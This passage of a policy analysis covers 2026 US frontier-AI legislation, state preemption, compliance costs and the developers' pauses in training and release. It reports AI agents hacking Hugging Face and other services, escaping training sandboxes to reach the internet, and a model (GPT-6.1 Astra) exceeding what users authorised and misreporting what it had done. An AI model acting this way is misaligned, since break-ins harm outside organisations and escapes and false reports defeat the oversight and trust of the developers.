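The licensed verifier would have to judge whether the largest companies' safeguards reach an "acceptable" level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe could pass, because its expected loss would be $100 billion. Estimates of both the benefits and the risk would also be very uncertain, and the developer would know much more about the benefits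 than anyone outside the company.

### Who could stop a model

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that no official now clearly has. It sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage as SB 53.

A provisional order could take effect as soon as the developer received it. If the Secretary served one on Oxbow, the invented developer, on 1 March, Oxbow would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The order would expire by 15 April unless he replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed if he made new findings. Oxbow could not ask a court to review the facts before the final order, but it could bring a constitutional claim at any time.

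This is a long time for a company to go without judicial review. The procedure would still give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June 2026. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, identify any repair that could remove it, and set the conditions for lifting the order. The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary, but could reject the advice.

Except through the emergency power, no federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction might not have prevented the June order, because Lutnick justified it by the risk of foreign military intelligence getting the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason. The bill also makes improper actions "unenforceable", but that does little about informal requests like the one to OpenAI, which are not enforceable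 anyway.

Trahan told an audience in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department "where the public can see it" instead of inside the national security apparatus. The bill would make final orders public, subject to redactions. The June framework for testing models is still unpublished.

### The price for the states

In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the bill was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate businesses that use AI. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive because it rests on general laws. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers might also survive because it falls outside the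 three areas.

Unlike the June draft, the bill puts no time limit on preemption. It also gives companies a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, which could leave a gap if the state laws lapsed immediately. In comments published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on an online forum, warned that if a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause standing, frontier developers could be subject to neither federal nor state rules.

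The bill went to two House committees in July. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties but had not become law. It will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised proposal in which federal law would set a minimum standard and more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the proposal would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build better ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

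A floor would remove most of what the industry wanted from a federal law, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state law. It would also create disputes about what "more protective" means. A court might have to compare the state and federal laws one provision at a time, including Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident.

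### The other bills

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this requirement with voluntary commitments. A company that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not make release depend on passing the tests.

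Hawley said in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". That fairly describes the change for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have shared unreleased models with the government since 2024, but compulsory testing would be a new constraint for a developer that has not taken part.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut those models down. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after a system caused certain catastrophic incidents.

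A shutdown switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until the attack had ended, so it could not have used a switch to stop them. A developer also cannot switch off a model whose weights other people have downloaded.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents entered secured systems without authorisation in July, so the ban might cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough.

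Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has released principles instead of a bill. She wants enforceable standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. She opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What it requires | Who could stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
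| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Reports, frameworks, audits | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Frontier developers | The same, with more on incidents and self-improvement | Not settled, since the text is unreleased | Stronger laws survive |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | Energy Department tests before release | Nobody on the basis of results, but untested models may not be released | No override known |
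| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of powerful frontier models | Ability to shut a model down | Homeland Security Secretary, after certain catastrophes | No override known |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced AI | Pause until a new agency exists | Congress, through the ban itself | No override known |
| Cantwell principles | Frontier developers | NIST standards, audits, incident reports | Not specified | No override by a weak federal standard |

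Two further proposals concern liability. A bill from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would leave state law in place, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. That standard could avoid the problem of proving intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company that expects to pay damages for its agents' break-ins has more reason to isolate its tests, though liability doesn't delay a release.

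Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a stricter bill. It would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until safeguards were in place and impose criminal penalties on employees who deployed them without permission. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a testing process led by NIST and a ban on software made to bypass safety controls. None of these proposals had a clear path to 60 votes in the Senate.

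### How China comes into the debate

China comes up more in arguments about the bills than in the bills themselves. The FRONTIER Act's definitions, emergency powers and preemption clause do not mention it. In his December 2025 order, Trump based his case against state laws partly on a race with adversaries. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument about China in September 2026, when he said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge.

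Johnson's argument applies to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop development, but much less to a bill that requires audits and incident reports. Opponents often treat the two as the same kind of threat to the American lead.

Supporters of safety rules have also begun to appeal to foreign competition. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argued that "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites" and that America needs both to stay ahead of its adversaries. A new House caucus on AI safety wants to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. In the examples here, the Republican leadership and the White House use the same appeal to argue against regulation. On chips, the appeal mostly supports stricter rules.

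### Lobbying and campaign money

The industry has lobbied both for a federal law and against strict versions of one. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation of frontier AI in June 2026, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A national law could help OpenAI by binding its rivals and replacing a growing number of state laws. CCIA also wants a single standard, but it was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

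Companies and their backers have also put large sums into elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that supports a single, light national standard. It started with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

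The effect of this spending is unclear. Industry pressure has worked best when it only had to persuade the president or a few leaders, as when executives got the May 2026 order cancelled or Nvidia got a chip measure removed from the 2025 defence bill. It has worked less well in open votes, most obviously on the moratorium. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, still won a House seat in November, and Fiefia, who also wrote AI safety legislation, won his primary in Utah. Two races in such different places provide little evidence about whether the money influenced other candidates.

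### The November election and the new majorities

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

These results are weak evidence that voters support frontier regulation in particular, because the poll combined AI with data centres, which voters often oppose over electricity prices and land. An October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation is better evidence, though its question did not separate frontier safety from other concerns.

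The new Democratic Senate majority is four votes short of ending a filibuster. Democrats are also 11 senators and 31 House members short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a veto, so they will need Republican votes for almost any law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump's veto favours a light law. The accord might offer one route to such a law, since its signatories accepted that codifying their commitments on audits and board oversight may make sense.

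The outgoing Congress has been more willing to help build AI than to regulate its developers. On 20 November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up federal permits for projects including data centres, and the House began debating it on 1 December, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026). Opponents object to its effects on the environment and tribal sovereignty. If the bill becomes law, it could speed up American AI development more than the repeal of Biden's reporting requirement did.

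From January, Democrats will control the committees, which can hold hearings and subpoena documents without Trump's signature. Incoming leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia, the administration's chip policy and what AI companies disclose about safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs oppose one because it would take work from their own committees.

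House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress within 48 hours of detecting a safety incident or a model acting against its developer's intentions. Compliance is voluntary. From January, a committee could subpoena records of past incidents, but a lasting duty to report new ones would require a statute.

A company that ignores a subpoena may not face punishment quickly. The House can refer the case to the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, or sue, which can take years. But a frontier developer that refused to explain an incident would also alarm its customers and investors. If documents showed that the developer had misled the public about its safeguards, the FTC or a state attorney general could use them too.

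A simple majority of the Senate can also reject Trump's nominees, which gives the Senate some influence over who runs the Commerce Department and the FTC. Congress has a stronger but riskier tool in its control of federal spending. It could refuse to fund the task force that challenges state laws, or give CAISI enough money to test more models, but Trump would have to sign the spending bill. He might accept those terms to keep the government open, or he might let it shut down.

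## Whether safety rules slow development: studies and a comparison of delays

Opponents of the bills in Congress argue that regulation would reduce American developers' lead over China. There is little direct evidence, because the first frontier laws took effect less than two years ago and cover only a few companies. Researchers have estimated compliance costs and studied how an older European law affected smaller companies. Developers' delays in 2026 are also informative, since the government caused some and the developers themselves caused others.

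### What compliance costs

Two of the most cited estimates concern the EU's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the first figure to Koh and colleagues (2024) and the second to Laurer and colleagues (2021). It argues that companies will have to automate compliance because human experts cannot keep up with larger and more complex systems.

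Neither figure describes a frontier model. The 17% comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission that covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For a system assumed to cost €170,000, the study added up the cost of five tasks: work on the training data (€2,763), record-keeping (€4,390), information for users (€3,627), human oversight (€7,764), and accuracy and robustness (€10,733). The total is €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. Laurer and colleagues pointed out that only a company that did none of this work already would pay the full amount. The €400,000 matches the study's upper estimate for setting up a quality management system and running it for a year.

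These costs do not grow in proportion to a model's budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024. Seventeen per cent of that is $1.19 billion, enough to pay 2,380 compliance staff $500,000 each.

A better estimate for a frontier developer starts from what the laws require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York requires much the same as California, mainly adding a registration programme and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, so a company can do most of the work once. Suppose that the invented developer Oxbow employs 20 people full-time on the Californian, New York and European duties, at $500,000 each, and spends another $10 million on lawyers and outside testers. The total would be $20 million a year, or about 0.3% of what OpenAI spent on computing power in 2024. For a company with $500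 million in revenue, which only just counts as large under SB 53, it would be 4% of revenue.

The staffing figure is a guess, and official estimates may be too low as well. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, a post from the American Enterprise Institute, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". It asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers at companies subject to California's privacy rules and a BIS rule, and they consistently predicted much higher costs than officials had. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence of how long a task takes, but reporting duties would take little time even if officials were badly wrong. Ten times BIS's estimate for its 2024 reporting proposal would be 50,000 hours a year, or fewer than two full-time employees at each of 15 companies.

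Safeguards cost much more than reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of agents used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. At that rate, monitoring $1 billion worth of computing would cost $200 million, ten times Oxbow's whole compliance budget. No American law required this monitoring when OpenAI introduced it, so estimates based on disclosure laws are a poor guide to what laws requiring particular safeguards would cost.

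### Lessons from Europe's data-protection law

The best studies of how regulation affects digital innovation concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the EU in May 2018 and limits how companies collect and use personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

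The economists then modeled which apps users want and when developers find it worthwhile to create them. They compared the long-run app market with and without the GDPR, and estimated that the regulation reduced both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third. They attribute most of this loss to new apps that were never created, because nobody can predict which apps will become popular. Their estimate doesn't include any gains in privacy.

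*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018, assuming that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. Relative to American ventures, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Together, those figures would mean that total investment roughly halved (0.824 × 0.604 ≈ 0.50), though they come from separate estimates. The data ended in September 2018, so some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

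Both studies are good evidence that a broad rule can deter small companies, but there is reason to doubt that their results apply to frontier developers. The GDPR applied even to an app made by one person, whereas most of SB 53's duties start at $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies covered at about five to eight. A company that spends billions can easily absorb a fixed cost that would make a hobbyist give up. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many free apps depended on for advertising income, while the frontier laws don't limit how much computing power developers can buy.

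Investors had little reason to fear SB 53 in particular. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. The Californian and European duties had already taken effect by then, though investors might have paid even more without them. The GDPR studies may be a better guide to the effect on start-ups approaching the revenue threshold, which are in a different position from Anthropic.

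Laws on AI can also support research directly. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud platform for researchers (California Legislature, 2025). If the state builds it, people outside the large companies will have more computing power.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies have repeatedly released AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. Most of the best-known delays involve laws other than AI safety rules, though critics often cite these delays as evidence against such rules.

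| Product | First wide release elsewhere | EU release | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023 | July 2023 | 2 months | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | April 2024 | March 2025 | 11 months | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | None named |

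Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data-protection regulator complained that it had not received enough information about the chatbot's effect on privacy. Meta postponed its assistant after the same regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed the delay of its AI features on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open their systems to rivals. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's competition chief, saw Apple's decision as a sign that it was using the features to hold off competitors.

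Sora also arrived late in Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, so EU law alone cannot explain that delay. All four products came out before August 2025, when the AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models began. Companies may have been preparing for those duties, but the duties did not yet apply. OpenAI released GPT-5 worldwide five days after they took effect. That is only weak evidence that the duties don't delay releases, because the Commission could not yet impose fines. A longer European delay since August 2026, when the Commission gained that power, would be stronger evidence that they do.

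In July 2024 Meta decided not to offer its next models that handle images in Europe at all, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Its main dispute was again over training on personal data. These cases show that regulation can delay AI products, sometimes by most of a year, but the laws involved concerned privacy and competition, not safety.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each research project to decide whether it could resume.

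OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on the results. Agents often get access to tools at this stage, which makes it a likely point for an escape. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model with "critical" hacking ability.

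The company said it slowed down because of the attack and early evidence of what Astra could do. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August many Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The two-week figure therefore understates how much research the company put off.

On 20 September an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got past a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had promised that for the most serious alerts, staff would pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. After stopping the run, the company suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

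That pause lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of the training environments and found previously unknown ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these vulnerabilities and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this only on 23 October, and by then it was training without internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

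OpenAI also delayed a release. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In Mint's example, a more persistent model gives up less easily on hard tasks but is also more likely to do something it shouldn't.

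OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

### Anthropic's and Meta's delays

Anthropic discovered over the summer that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

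Anthropic's next delay was longer and did not follow an incident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

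Anthropic is using its pause in releasing advanced models to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others will follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is also setting up computing systems that better protect model weights.

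Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). That would be roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait, with an exception for safety work. Such a rule would slow development, since that is its purpose.

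Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He did not say by how long, so the delay is hard to compare with the others.

### Comparing the delays

| Delay in 2026 | What it delayed | Length | Stated cause | Over by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access to released models | 18 days | Foreign military intelligence | Yes |
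| Government request on GPT-5.6 | Release | 13 days | Hacking ability | Yes |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models for release | 2 weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Yes |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | Training | At least 10 days | The same | Yes, on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use | 11 days | Agent reached the internet | Yes, on 1 October |
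| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | 17 to 47 days | Model exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | Yes, replaced by GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests | Unclear |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Higher safety standard, no incident | No |
| Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | Not announced | Safety measures need to keep up | No |
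| Meta, Muse | Release | Not announced | Safety and security | Unclear |
| Chips and power, any developer | Training and release | Rarely announced | Supply | No fixed end |

The developers' own decisions caused longer delays than the government's did, and only the developers' decisions are known to have stopped training. OpenAI's August and September pauses total about 25 days. Anthropic's pretraining delay will last at least 42 days, more than twice as long as the June export order.

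These lengths are not fully comparable. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its August pause, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits to pretrain the next one. The June order cut off all customers' access to two finished models. The companies also chose when to begin their own pauses, so they could pick a time when stopping was less disruptive.

According to Ortutay, Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about 17% to 35% of the American lead, based on the estimates of four to eight months. But the country would lose that much only if every leading American developer waited. OpenAI had resumed training by then and released a new model two weeks before Amodei's announcement. If another American company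 stays at the frontier, Anthropic can lose its place there without shortening the American lead.

### Shortages of chips and power

Shortages are harder to date, because a developer that lacks chips usually trains a smaller model or limits its customers instead of announcing a pause. One unusually clear case came in February 2025, when Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips used to train and run models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to customers on its most expensive plan and to others about a week later. That November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

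A cluster at Biden's reporting threshold, running at 40% of its top speed, needs about 29 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. If a fifth of its chips have no power, the same run takes 36 days. For a run ten times as large, the delay is about ten weeks instead of one. The developer could avoid the delay by shrinking the run by a fifth, but the model would be weaker.

A lasting shortage of this size could therefore delay a company longer than any government action of 2026, and it would affect every model the company trains. It can also make other delays less harmful to the company. For example, if Anthropic had been short of chips in November, postponing pretraining would have freed some for customers. There is no evidence that Anthropic postponed it for this reason, but outsiders could not easily tell.

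### Whether companies paused because they feared the law

Developers' own pauses seem to show that safety problems slow companies more than safety rules do. Sceptics can reply that the companies paused because they feared regulation, lawsuits or lost contracts, in which case the law caused part of the delay.

OpenAI had reason to fear both government action and lawsuits. The FTC had reportedly begun its inquiry before the company disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. In July a senior Commerce Department official had warned developers that the department had tools to limit the spread of their models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue.

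However, the timing fits this explanation badly. OpenAI's August pause came before the Senate probe, California's subpoena and the state lawsuits. Its September pause was shorter, although scrutiny had grown. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, a day after an FTC official confirmed the inquiry and the same day that California's Attorney General served the subpoena. It did not announce the restart for three weeks. If OpenAI had paused mainly to reassure investigators, it would have had good reason to wait a little longer, or at least to announce the restart sooner.

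Ordinary technical reasons explain most of what OpenAI did. It could not safely train agents in an environment from which they kept escaping, and it used the second pause to find the escape routes. GPT-6.1 was also a flawed product, because business customers do not want an agent that does unrequested work and then misreports it. OpenAI might have held that model back even without any law or regulator. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral". The word "seemingly" is important because the June review framework is secret, so officials could have asked for changes without anyone outside knowing.

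A technical need is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's delay, since no incident prompted it. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that power in Washington was about to change hands and that calls for restrictions were growing. California had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier. Anthropic might have wanted to look careful before the new Congress arrived.

But Amodei was asking for much more regulation than Congress seemed likely to pass. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he presented Anthropic's actions as a demonstration of the principles he wants in a federal law. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. This suggests that Anthropic slowed down partly to influence regulation, which is a different motive from fear of it. Such a law would also impose burdens on rivals that Anthropic had already accepted.

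Fear of losing federal contracts is an even weaker explanation for Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already excluded it and a court had upheld the exclusion in September. Its remaining customers and new shareholders mattered more. Ortutay reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how shareholders viewed the delay, because many other things move share prices.

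A company's stated motives are also incomplete evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't do the right thing, and is sometimes forced into decisions by pressures outsiders cannot see. Legal risk probably contributed to all of these decisions, because any large company considers it, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause. Much of the legal risk came from state law and ordinary liability, which existed before any federal policy on frontier models.

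### Whether rules can speed adoption

Supporters of safety rules argue that the rules can make customers more willing to use AI. Suppose a bank expects an agent to save it $10 million a year but fears that an unsafe one would cost it $40 million. If the bank thinks there is a 30% chance the agent is unsafe, the expected cost is $12 million and it doesn't buy. If a reliable audit cuts that chance to 5%, the expected cost falls to $2 million and buying makes sense.

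A law can help here because the bank cannot inspect the model, and a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one. An audit with an enforceable standard lets the careful developer prove that it is careful. The customers this attracted would bring in more money for training, so a rule that delayed one release could still speed up development over several years.

The argument is sound in theory, but the evidence for it is weak. A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it, yet 66% already used it regularly. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it, so distrust may limit sensitive uses, such as letting an agent make payments, more than general use.

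The effect would also depend on the kind of rule. SB 53 requires a company to describe its safeguards, which helps customers who can judge the description. Independent audits would help more customers if the auditors are strict. A sudden government order can have the opposite effect, as it did in June when businesses lost access to Fable 5 without warning.

### How researchers could measure the effect

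Five to eight large companies are too few to measure a safety law's effect by comparing developers just above its threshold with those just below it. Comparing states does not work either, because a developer normally releases a model in California and Texas on the same day. New York's and Illinois's laws will mostly cover the same companies that California's already does.

Comparing release dates before and after a law would also take a long time to give a clear answer. Suppose the wait between a company's major releases typically varies by about 60 days in either direction, and researchers have 16 releases from before the law and 16 from after it. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages would be about 21 days (60 × √(1/16 + 1/16)). A real delay of two weeks would be smaller than that uncertainty, so the comparison could not reliably detect it.

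Internal records would be more useful. Developers keep schedules showing when they expected to finish a model, when each test ended and what delayed the release. If a company gave an auditor its planned release date before a government review began, the auditor could later separate the days spent waiting for officials from those spent on the company's own repairs. Congressional committees could also subpoena schedules and the messages in which executives explained a pause. Evidence that lawyers had requested the pause over engineers' objections would support the claim that the company feared regulation, while messages that discussed only containment would weaken it.

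Officials could learn more from randomized trials. The June framework allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model. The government could randomly assign similarly dangerous models to either a 14-day review or the full 30 days. If the models with longer reviews came out 16 days later, the review would be causing the delay. If they came out at the same time, developers would be using the extra days for work they had to do anyway. A similar trial could test the claim about trust by showing an auditor's report to some business customers but not others, and comparing how many in each group buy.
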